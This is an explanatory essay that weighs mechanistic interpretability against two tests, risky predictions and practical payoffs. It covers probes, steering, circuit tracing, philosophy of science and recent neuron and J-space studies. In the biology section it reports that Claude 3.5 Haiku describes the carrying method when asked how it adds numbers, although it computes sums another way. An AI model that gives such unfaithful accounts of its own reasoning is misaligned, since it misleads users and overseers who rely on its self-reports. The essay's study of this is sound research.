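# Novel predictions and practical payoffs as tests of mechanistic interpretability

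## What mechanistic interpretability claims, and the two tests put to it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts and steps inside the network that produce it. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by arithmetic on a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. Developers choose a training procedure that adjusts the weights over many examples. The finished network can translate text or write code by methods that its developers did not specify and usually do not know. Interpretability researchers want to recover those methods, roughly as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled file.

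Mechanistic interpretability in its present form dates from 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed that networks contain features people can study and understand, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces the field through the same three proposals, though most of the research now concerns large language models.

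Researchers disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require mechanistic work to examine a network's internals and intervene on them to establish cause and effect. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as closer control. Each half of that definition gives a test of the field. The first is whether anyone has used knowledge of a network's internals to make predictions that could easily have failed but came true. The second is whether anyone has done something useful with that knowledge.

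### Activations, features and directions

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduces its methods with the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A good language model continues with "Austin". It may reach that answer by working out that the state is Texas, which the sentence doesn't name, and then looking up the capital, or it may reach the same answer through a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

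A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Activations depend on the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

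A feature is a property of the input or the coming output that the network represents internally, such as "the state in question is Texas" or "the next word is a capital city". A neuron is a single unit whose activation is one number. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features in patterns across many neurons. A list of activations is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A feature's direction is the vector along which the network represents it. If *h* is the activation vector and *d* is a Texas direction of length one, the dot product *h·d* (found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results) measures how strongly "Texas" is present.

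The usual explanation for the mixed neurons is superposition. A layer with three neurons has room for three features at right angles to one another. A fourth must overlap with at least one of them. If it points equally along all three axes, then whenever it is active at strength 1, each of the other three features will seem to be active at about 0.58. The network can tolerate these false readings if each feature is rarely active, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be almost at right angles to one another. This explanation is still a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues consider it well supported that networks represent some features as directions, but the stronger claim that they represent every feature this way is false for some models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed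 neurons.

### What each tool does

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. For the Dallas sentence, a researcher would write several hundred similar sentences about cities in different states, run them through the model, save the activations at the last word in some middle layer, and label each set "Texas" or "not Texas". The classifier learns a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for Texas and low otherwise. It then has to work on cities outside its training set, because it may only have learned a list of names.

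Steering changes the activations as the model runs. The researcher averages the activations over many Texas sentences, does the same for California sentences, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction *d*. Changing *h* to *h* + *αd* during a new sentence pushes the model from one state towards the other, and the size of *α* determines how strongly.

In ablation, researchers remove an internal component or a direction to see what the network can no longer do. To remove a direction *d* of length one, they subtract the part of the activations *h* that lies along it, so that *h* becomes *h* − (*h·d*)*d*. The crude way to remove a whole component is to set its output to zero. That can put the network into a state that no real sentence would produce, and a wrong answer may then reflect general disruption. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a gentler variant, resampling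 ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on a different sentence of the same type. This method requires researchers to prepare matching pairs of sentences.

Activation patching uses such pairs to find where a piece of information matters. It takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the Dallas sentence and answers "Austin". In the second, "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", the model answers "Sacramento", and the researcher saves the activations. In the third, the model processes the Dallas sentence again, but the researcher replaces the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "Sacramento", that spot carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. Repeating the third run at every layer and position produces a map of where the answer depends on the city. The map does not show information the two sentences share,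 such as the fact that the answer must be a capital.

Each of these tools needs a researcher who already has a property or a pair of inputs in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is for finding features that nobody has thought to look for. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned list:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction on the list, and each *f* measures how active that feature is. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing *h* closely and for leaving nearly all the *f* values at zero. It doesn't name the features, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label such as "Texas".

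An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network. A transcoder is a related model that imitates a step of computation. It learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, also using a few active features. This makes it possible to calculate how much one feature contributes to another later in the network, which is the basis of circuit tracing. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a transcoder of 30 million features, kept the original model's attention patterns, and added correction terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. For a given sentence, they could then draw a graph of features linked by their influence on one another. They pruned the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. The result is a proposed circuit, a set of connected internal components said to carry out one task.

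In their graph for the Dallas sentence, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the imitation, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

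### Three kinds of claim

"We found the Texas feature" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The weakest version is that a researcher can read the property from the activations. A probe is enough to show this, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes positions in a network where a probe can easily decode information that has no effect on the output, and other positions that affect the output although a probe can decode little from them.

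A stronger version of the claim is that the property causes the behaviour, so that changing "Texas" changes the answer. Only an intervention can show this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position*, a paper on causal inference, that an intervention supports a claim only about the inputs on which it was tried, and does not establish that the researcher has found *the* mechanism. Steering needs particular care because a strong enough push towards "say Sacramento" in the last layer would make almost any sentence end in "Sacramento", even one about cooking. The experimenter would have caused the behaviour without learning anything about how the model normally answers questions about capitals.

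The most ambitious claim is that researchers know the whole mechanism, including which parts take part, what each one does, and how they combine to give the answer. According to Sharkey and colleagues, people who propose a circuit commonly check whether it behaves like the full network on the task (faithfulness), includes every part that matters (completeness), and leaves out every part that doesn't (minimality). These checks are hard because networks often have backup components that take over when another fails, so ablating a part that matters a good deal may show no effect.

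Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, go further and argue that good scores on such checks do not by themselves identify a mechanism. For example, a patching result points to one pathway only if the patch did not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive, and researchers rarely state that assumption, let alone test it. Barez and colleagues are less severe, but they also treat "this intervention changes the behaviour" as a much weaker claim than "this is the mechanism", and they note that explanations of mechanisms are often incomplete.

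| Tool | What it can support on its own | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A researcher can read the property from the activations | Whether the network uses it |
| Steering | Pushing along this direction changes the behaviour | Whether the network relies on this direction when left alone |
| Ablation | The network needs this part for the inputs tested | What the part does, and which backups exist |
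| Activation patching | A difference between two inputs takes effect through this place | What happens before and after it, and by which other routes |
| Sparse autoencoder | A readable list of candidate features | Whether a different list would fit as well, and whether the features cause anything |
| Transcoder and circuit tracing | A detailed hypothesis about the mechanism | Whether the original network works like its imitation |

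No single tool reveals the whole mechanism, so researchers combine them. They use an SAE or a traced circuit to suggest an explanation, then ablation or patching to check it.

### The two tests

Many researchers work on interpretability because they expect it to make AI systems safer. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested. Outside observers can also find it hard to tell a correct explanation of a network's internal workings from a merely plausible one.

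One test is whether the field has made risky predictions that came true. A risky prediction is made before the result is known and would probably be false if the proposed mechanism were wrong. "Changing these activations will change the answer" is hardly risky, because damage to almost any heavily used part of a network will change something. "Replacing Texas with California in these activations will change the answer to Sacramento, but won't change answers to questions about rivers" is much riskier. An explanation fitted to results already known is called an accommodation, and it counts for less because a flexible enough explanation can fit nearly any result.

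The other test is payoff, meaning a result that someone used to make a decision or do a task better than they otherwise could. Judging this requires a comparison with a black-box baseline, a method that uses only the model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or training data. If asking the model a few questions works as well as studying its circuits for a year, the circuit research fails this test, even if its findings are correct. Sharkey and colleagues set a similar standard, which is a fair comparison with the relevant alternatives on real tasks that weren't chosen to favor the method.

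A result can pass one test and fail the other. Imagine a team that studies how a model handles city names shared by two states. They conclude that the model picks a state when it processes the city's name, and that later words don't change the choice. So they predict that "in Maine, the capital of the state containing Portland is" will get the correct answer, Augusta, while "the capital of the state containing Portland, the one in Maine, is" will get Salem, the capital of Oregon. If the model used the whole sentence, it would answer Augusta both times. The team writes the prediction down before testing it on fifty shared names, and it holds for forty-six. This is a real success for their account, but the company that runs the model had already found, by trying a few phrasings, that users should put the state first, and it does nothing differently after reading the paper.

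Suppose a homework service wants to catch its model's wrong answers before pupils see them. Its engineers train a probe on the model's activations from correct and incorrect answers. The probe catches more errors than a second model that reads the answers, and it costs less to run. The service sends the flagged answers to a human tutor, and complaints fall by half. This is a clear practical payoff, but nobody has said what the probe detects. It might be something like uncertainty or the rarity of the place names. The engineers expected the probe to work, but its success didn't test any account of the mechanism.

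The tests can also overlap. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) want researchers to check their progress against concrete tasks, but allow that the task can be a falsifiable prediction when a project aims at understanding.

Experts read the record of mechanistic interpretability in three ways. Some think the field already makes real discoveries. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recently offered an unusually hopeful version of this view, that most neurons in current language models have one main job that a person can understand. Others, including Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, think that usefulness is the right test and that researchers fool themselves too easily without it. A third group suspects that much of the work consists of explanations fitted after the fact. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) support this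 worry in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where they point out that the standard methods can give plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

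## Why a prediction made in advance counts for more than an explanation given afterwards

Predictivism is the view that a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from explaining one already known. Philosophers have argued over it since the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell defended it by arguing that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. Later philosophers offered other reasons, and these affect which interpretability results deserve credit.

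### Popper and Lakatos

Karl Popper's version of this argument began with a comparison he made in Vienna in 1919. He was doing social work with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. As Popper recalled in *Science* (1957), he once described a child who did not seem to fit the theory, and Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child. Popper realised that Adler could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. Under Adler's theory, the first man needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that would count against the theory.

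Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers could check by photographing stars during an eclipse. Popper admitted in a footnote that older physics could yield about half the effect, so much of the risk lay in the exact number. Arthur Eddington's observations of the 1919 eclipse might have shown no bending, but they supported Einstein. Popper concluded that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions.

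Imre Lakatos thought that Popper gave up on theories too quickly. Newton's theory could not properly explain the motion of the moon when he published it, and physicists were right to keep it anyway. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) judged whole research programmes over time. A programme has a core of ideas that its members defend and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they will adjust. In a progressive programme, the theory leads people to new facts. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back on schedule after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, people only adjust their assumptions to fit facts they already know.

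Lakatos also asked for patience with young research programmes, which may need decades before their predictions start to succeed. Mechanistic interpretability in its present form is about six years old. A short list of successful predictions would not condemn the field, but it would be a bad sign if researchers only revised their explanations after each surprise.

### Evidence used to build the theory

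Popper and Lakatos counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared, which is too strict. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein's theory explained it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, notes that philosophers often still count the explanation as a prediction, because the oddity seems to have played no part in constructing the theory.

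John Worrall developed this idea, which philosophers call use-novelty. His standard example is the wave theory of light. The theory doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, so a physicist shines the lamp through two slits, measures the bright and dark bands, and calculates the wavelength from them. The theory now fits the bands perfectly, but this is weak evidence that light is a wave, because the physicist used the bands to fill in a missing number. The bands do support the conditional claim that if light is a wave, sodium light has this wavelength. The theory also implied a white spot in the middle of a certain shadow, and because nobody had to adjust the theory to get this result, the spot supported the wave theory itself.

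Steering experiments raise the same problem. Suppose a researcher believes that a model represents "Texas" as a direction, and tries every layer and many strengths until the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The successful setting shows where the direction would be if it exists. It is much weaker evidence that the direction does exist, because the researcher chose the layer and strength to get that answer.

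Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, argues that what matters is the severity of the test, and that novelty is only a rough guide to it. A hypothesis passes a severe test when the data fit it and so good a fit would be very improbable if it were false. Someone who searches through 20 factors for a correlation, using the usual 1-in-20 threshold for significance, will find at least one by chance about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so a correlation found this way has not passed a severe test.

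A hypothesis built from the data can still pass a severe test. When someone dented Mayo's 1976 Camaro, she searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. She found one, and the police had its driver back it into the Camaro. The fin fitted the dent perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Mayo had used the dent to pick her suspect, but such a close match would have been extremely unlikely with the wrong car.

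### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the second of Mayo's conditions matters. Suppose that before an experiment, a proposed mechanism has a probability of 0.2. If the mechanism is real, the predicted result has a probability of 0.9. Let *p* be the probability of the same result if the mechanism is not real. When the result comes in, the probability of the mechanism becomes

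(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *p*)

If *p* is 0.1, this is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. If *p* is 0.8, it is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, which is hardly more than before the experiment. The probability also falls further when the risky prediction fails, to about 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the safe one.

Timing matters because it affects *p*, the chance of getting the reported result when the mechanism isn't there. Suppose that a single analysis has a 0.1 chance of showing the effect without the mechanism, and that the researcher tries fifteen independent analyses and reports the one that worked. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.79. Even if a real mechanism were certain to show up in one of the fifteen, its probability should rise only to about 0.24. Readers who hear only about the successful analysis will assume that *p* is 0.1 and put the mechanism's probability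 at 0.69. Their assumption about *p* would be correct if the researcher had named the analysis in advance.

A flexible theory causes similar trouble even without a search through many analyses, because it can overfit. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten measurements, including their errors, and will then probably miss the eleventh. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against this risk. One guard is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the existing data, then subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter therefore improves the score only if it raises that logarithm by more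 than one.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If we know nothing else, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit. If both propose the same theory, or if we can calculate the Akaike score for each theory, it no longer matters that Penny predicted some of the data.

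### The case that timing is irrelevant

John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought prediction seems to matter because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. On this view, support for a theory depends only on its logical relation to all the evidence. Colin Howson gave the example of someone who draws many tickets from an urn, notes what fraction are black, and proposes that about the same fraction of all the tickets are black. The data produced the hypothesis and also support it very well.

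In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall found no scientifically significant role for whether a claim was made before or after the evidence was known. He discussed two examples. The first, by Patrick Maher, seems to favour claims made in advance. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next will be heads. Another person names all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. In the second example, Marc Lange changed the 99 tosses so that they alternate strictly between tails and heads. There is then little reason to trust one person more than the other, since anyone can see the pattern.

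Mill and Keynes were right that the timing of an explanation is not evidence in itself. If readers knew every analysis a researcher had tried and every adjustment she had made, they could work out *p* for themselves, and an explanation given after the result would be worth as much as the same explanation given before it. So readers should not dismiss an interpretability result merely because the explanation came second. But readers almost never know all of this. Douglas and Magnus (2013) argue in *State of the field* that scientists in general work with incomplete knowledge and imperfectly stated theories, and that a successful prediction gives some assurance about what they cannot check directly. This weaker form of predictivism, in which prediction is a sign of some other virtue, has wide support among philosophers.

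### Why interpretability is exposed to overfitting

Even a small network's behaviour has a very large number of possible explanations. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model often used in this research, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. These 156 components form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 groups of three. A researcher can ablate each group in several ways, on any set of prompts, and score the effect with any of several metrics. Méloux and colleagues add that networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well. A method that searches more candidates is more likely to return a false explanation that fits by chance.

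In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much these choices matter. He fixed his analysis plan in advance and drafted two abstracts, one for each outcome, so that he could not present either outcome as a surprise. He used a standard task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. He varied seven settings of the circuit-finding procedure, including the ablation method, the metric and the wording of the prompts, and took every option from published code.

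Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. The most common conclusion, at 41%, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in the early layers. The next, at 28%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in the late layers. Two combinations picked at random led to different conclusions 73% of the time, or 59% of the time when they used the same metric. The circuits agreed with one another more than random circuits of the same size did, so they were not arbitrary. Mahale studied only one small model and one task, but in that case a researcher who chose the settings after seeing the circuits could have published either of the two most common conclusions.

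Interpretability researchers can write new prompts and test a prediction the same afternoon, an advantage over astronomers such as Halley, who had to wait for his comet to return. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene at any point. Researchers who find an explanation while exploring can therefore write it down, leave it unchanged and test it on fresh data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also allows unlimited exploration, as long as researchers label it.

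Testing an explanation on new prompts of the same kind can't always distinguish it from a rival. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could answer "Austin" by first identifying Texas or by using a memorised link between the two cities. Both methods could give the same answers for a thousand other cities, so only an experiment in which their results would differ can show which one the model uses. One such experiment is to replace Texas with California inside the network, which should change the answer to Sacramento only if the model uses the state to find the capital.

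### Four questions for any result

These arguments lead to four questions.

1. Did the researchers state the prediction before they saw the data? The best evidence is a dated document that names the prompts, the intervention, the metric and the result that would count as failure. If the fact was already known, the question becomes whether they needed it to arrive at their explanation. A "no" to advance statement is not fatal, but it means that readers need to know what else the researchers tried.

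2. How likely was the result without the mechanism? This is *p* in the arithmetic above, and it has to allow for rival mechanisms, general damage to the network and the number of attempts. Researchers can often estimate part of it. If steering along random directions of the same length produces the same change four times in ten, *p* is at least about 0.4, however elegant the explanation.

3. Could a cheaper method have given the same answer? Alan Musgrave proposed in 1974 that a prediction is novel if it does not also follow from the best rival theory. In interpretability, the rival is often a black-box baseline. Suppose a team examines a model's internals and forecasts that training it on sarcastic reviews will make it ruder. Anyone could have guessed that, so the forecast's success is poor evidence for the team's mechanism and of little use to the developer.

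4. Has anyone else confirmed or used it? Other researchers make their own choices of prompts and settings, so their agreement is a check on the freedom that Mahale measured. It also guards against a weakness of prediction that Dellsén identifies: scientists who have announced a prediction have a motive to doctor the data, whereas nobody can have doctored old data to fit a theory that did not yet exist. Practical use, as with the homework service's probe, is better evidence of payoff than of mechanism.

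## The view that the field already makes real discoveries

Some interpretability researchers think they have already discovered things about neural networks that nobody had known about or designed, and that they keep finding more with better instruments. They think it is too early to ask for general laws, because the field is at a stage similar to early cell biology. Robert Hooke saw cells in a slice of cork in 1665, but biologists had no general theory of the cell until the 1830s.

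### Biology as the model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues, compares neural networks to organisms because simple processes produce both: training produces intricate networks, as evolution has produced intricate organisms. New instruments such as the microscope have often driven progress in biology, and Lindsey and colleagues hoped that tools like circuit tracing would do the same for the study of networks. For instance, they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along two routes at once, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. Nobody had taught the model this method. When a user asks how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the one, which would mislead anyone who trusted the explanation. However, circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account for only about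 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case to a wider public in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He described results that began with neurons for cars and wheels in image models and led to an SAE that found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing the bridge into unrelated conversations. Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts, so most were still unknown. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for models before they became too powerful, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. This goal is not quite a prediction, but it will soon be possible to check whether Anthropic has met it.

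Lee Sharkey, the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defended the field differently in *Mech Interp Is Not Pre-Paradigmatic* (2025). He argued that interpretability has already had two paradigms, though people often say it has none yet. The term comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who held that a mature science has a paradigm, a shared set of assumptions and methods. Researchers solve puzzles within it, which Kuhn called normal science, until too many results don't fit and they start looking for a new one. In Sharkey's first paradigm, researchers studied individual neurons and circuits, until they found too many mixed neurons. In the second, they attributed the mixing to superposition and turned to SAEs. Some results don't fit that paradigm either, such as features that split into finer ones when researchers train a larger SAE. Sharkey hopes for a third, in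 which researchers would break a network's weights into parts instead of its activations.

On this account, a field can change its basic terms every few years and still be healthy. But a field can have a paradigm or good instruments and still be wrong. Chemists who believed in phlogiston had a paradigm, and astronomers with good telescopes mapped canals on Mars, but neither phlogiston nor the canals existed.

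### Cammarata's case against tangled neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had left its first paradigm for a bad reason that he had helped supply. In 2019, he and Chris Olah were studying InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature wherever it had room, so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print.

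He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, he and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He kept the size and training data the same but added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He could then easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the small versions should have been the most tangled. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is his best evidence, because the two explanations imply different results.

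He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, tools and scoring all changed in between.

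One objection is that "one main job" can be interpreted too broadly. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds meanings during training that build on its earlier ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He has watched neurons develop this way, so there is some evidence for the idea. Still, people can connect almost any two things by a chain of small steps. Even cat faces and car fronts, the most famous mixed pair, both have two round shiny things side by side. The claim would be easier to refute if it were used to predict, from an early snapshot of a network, which meanings a neuron will pick up next.

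Cammarata concedes much of this. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing. He included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one. He thinks the exact figure matters much less than why two things share a neuron.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied the same question by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about password-cracking software and on another about the Gospels. The inputs are unrelated, but both times the neuron pushes the model towards "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time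 or less.

This supports Cammarata's claim if "at once" is taken literally, since the John neuron is still used for two unrelated facts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A researcher may therefore be able to interpret each neuron involved and still have no single place to edit.

Even if Cammarata is entirely right, his essay counts partly against the view it supports. The field corrected itself, as sciences should, but only about seven years after two of its leading researchers misread a standard example.

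### Predicting when a neuron fires

A month later, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a more formal study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its error in predicting text by only 2.9%, so they concentrated on strong activations. They traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, then grouped the results into "modes", each a different function the neuron performs. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

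These measurements leave room for choice about where one mode ends and another begins. A language model can also find a theme in nearly any set of passages. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random directions as a baseline for this part of the work, to test whether a neuron has fewer separate functions than an arbitrary direction in the same space. Beating that baseline would show that neurons are better units than arbitrary directions, but not necessarily better than SAE features.

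The predictions come in the last part. AI agents experimented on a neuron and wrote a short description of it, which a judge model then had to use in four ways.

- **Detection.** The judge said whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Mode classification.** The judge had to work out which of the neuron's modes was active.
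- **Simulation.** The judge estimated how strongly the neuron would fire at each token. Researchers can then switch the neuron off, which makes the model worse, and put the estimates in its place. In strong-firing passages, the estimates recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
- **Input synthesis.** The judge wrote new text to excite the neuron, and the neuron fired more strongly than it had anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

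Detection is a strict prediction if the passages are new, but not a very risky one. "Mentions US states" would be a poor description of a neuron that responds to Colorado, but it would still do well against random text. Passages about other states, such as Utah, would be a harder test. In mode classification, the researchers drew the groups themselves, which weakens the test. Simulation is much more demanding, because a description that gets the subject right but the strength of the response wrong will do badly, and the score depends on the model's own performance. Input synthesis is a prediction about text that didn't exist beforehand. Its record-breaking result is a little less impressive than it sounds, since a paragraph crammed with Colorado place names might activate the neuron more strongly than anything people normally write, even if the description were only roughly right.

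All four are predictions about a neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but compares it with the field's original purpose, which included anticipating harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. The objection is that how interpretable a network looks depends on the text researchers use. For instance, a 2.9% rise in average error could conceal the complete loss of an ability that ordinary text rarely requires. The post also points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these techniques work on models with unpublished designs. Shone and Dunlap's experiments don't settle either point, since they too used open-weight models.

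### The J-space

Anthropic's most ambitious recent claim of discovery concerns the J-space, the name it gave in July 2026 to a small part of its Claude models' activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for whatever a model could put into words if asked.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A small change to the activations *h* at a middle layer changes the activations at the last layer, and a table of derivatives called a Jacobian records by how much. They averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand prompts to get one matrix *J* for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then calculates

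scores = *W J h*

where *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The top of the list consists of words that *h* tends to make the model produce, now or later. Each word has its own direction, and the J-space contains the patterns that researchers can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider and ant components of the activations and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps could also change a rhyme that the model had planned. Swapping the animals took effect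 about 17 percent earlier than swapping the numbers. If the spider direction just contained a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In a further, more convincing control, the researchers located the unspoken word without using the lens and split its representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the outside part from putting the word back into the J-space at later layers.

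Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across enough layers, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

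Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes J-space words as being on the model's mind, but the measurement concerns only which words a pattern of activations makes more likely. The larger claim comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes and that people become conscious of information when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of these processes.

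Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the J-space and what a model can report is partly true by construction, because they built the lens from effects on output. They did not use silent reasoning to build the lens, so the finding that the J-space plays a role in silent reasoning is use-novel in Worrall's terms and counts for more. But that finding surprised them, and nobody had predicted it.

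Two later results come closer. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, read an early draft. Their commentary with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), objected that the draft lacked evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They proposed gradually strengthening a signal given to the model and looking for a threshold. Anthropic's researchers then blended two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations changed in proportion to the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they jumped from one country to the other.

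So outsiders predicted a result before the experiment, using a theory older than any large language model. But the result might have appeared even without a workspace. Janiak and colleagues, whom the Anthropic paper cites, had already found sharp boundaries of this kind in the middle layers of language models. The jump also appeared in the activations as a whole, although it sharpened somewhat faster in the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache suggested a second test, in which the model has to keep track of two things at once, and its arithmetic got only moderately worse.

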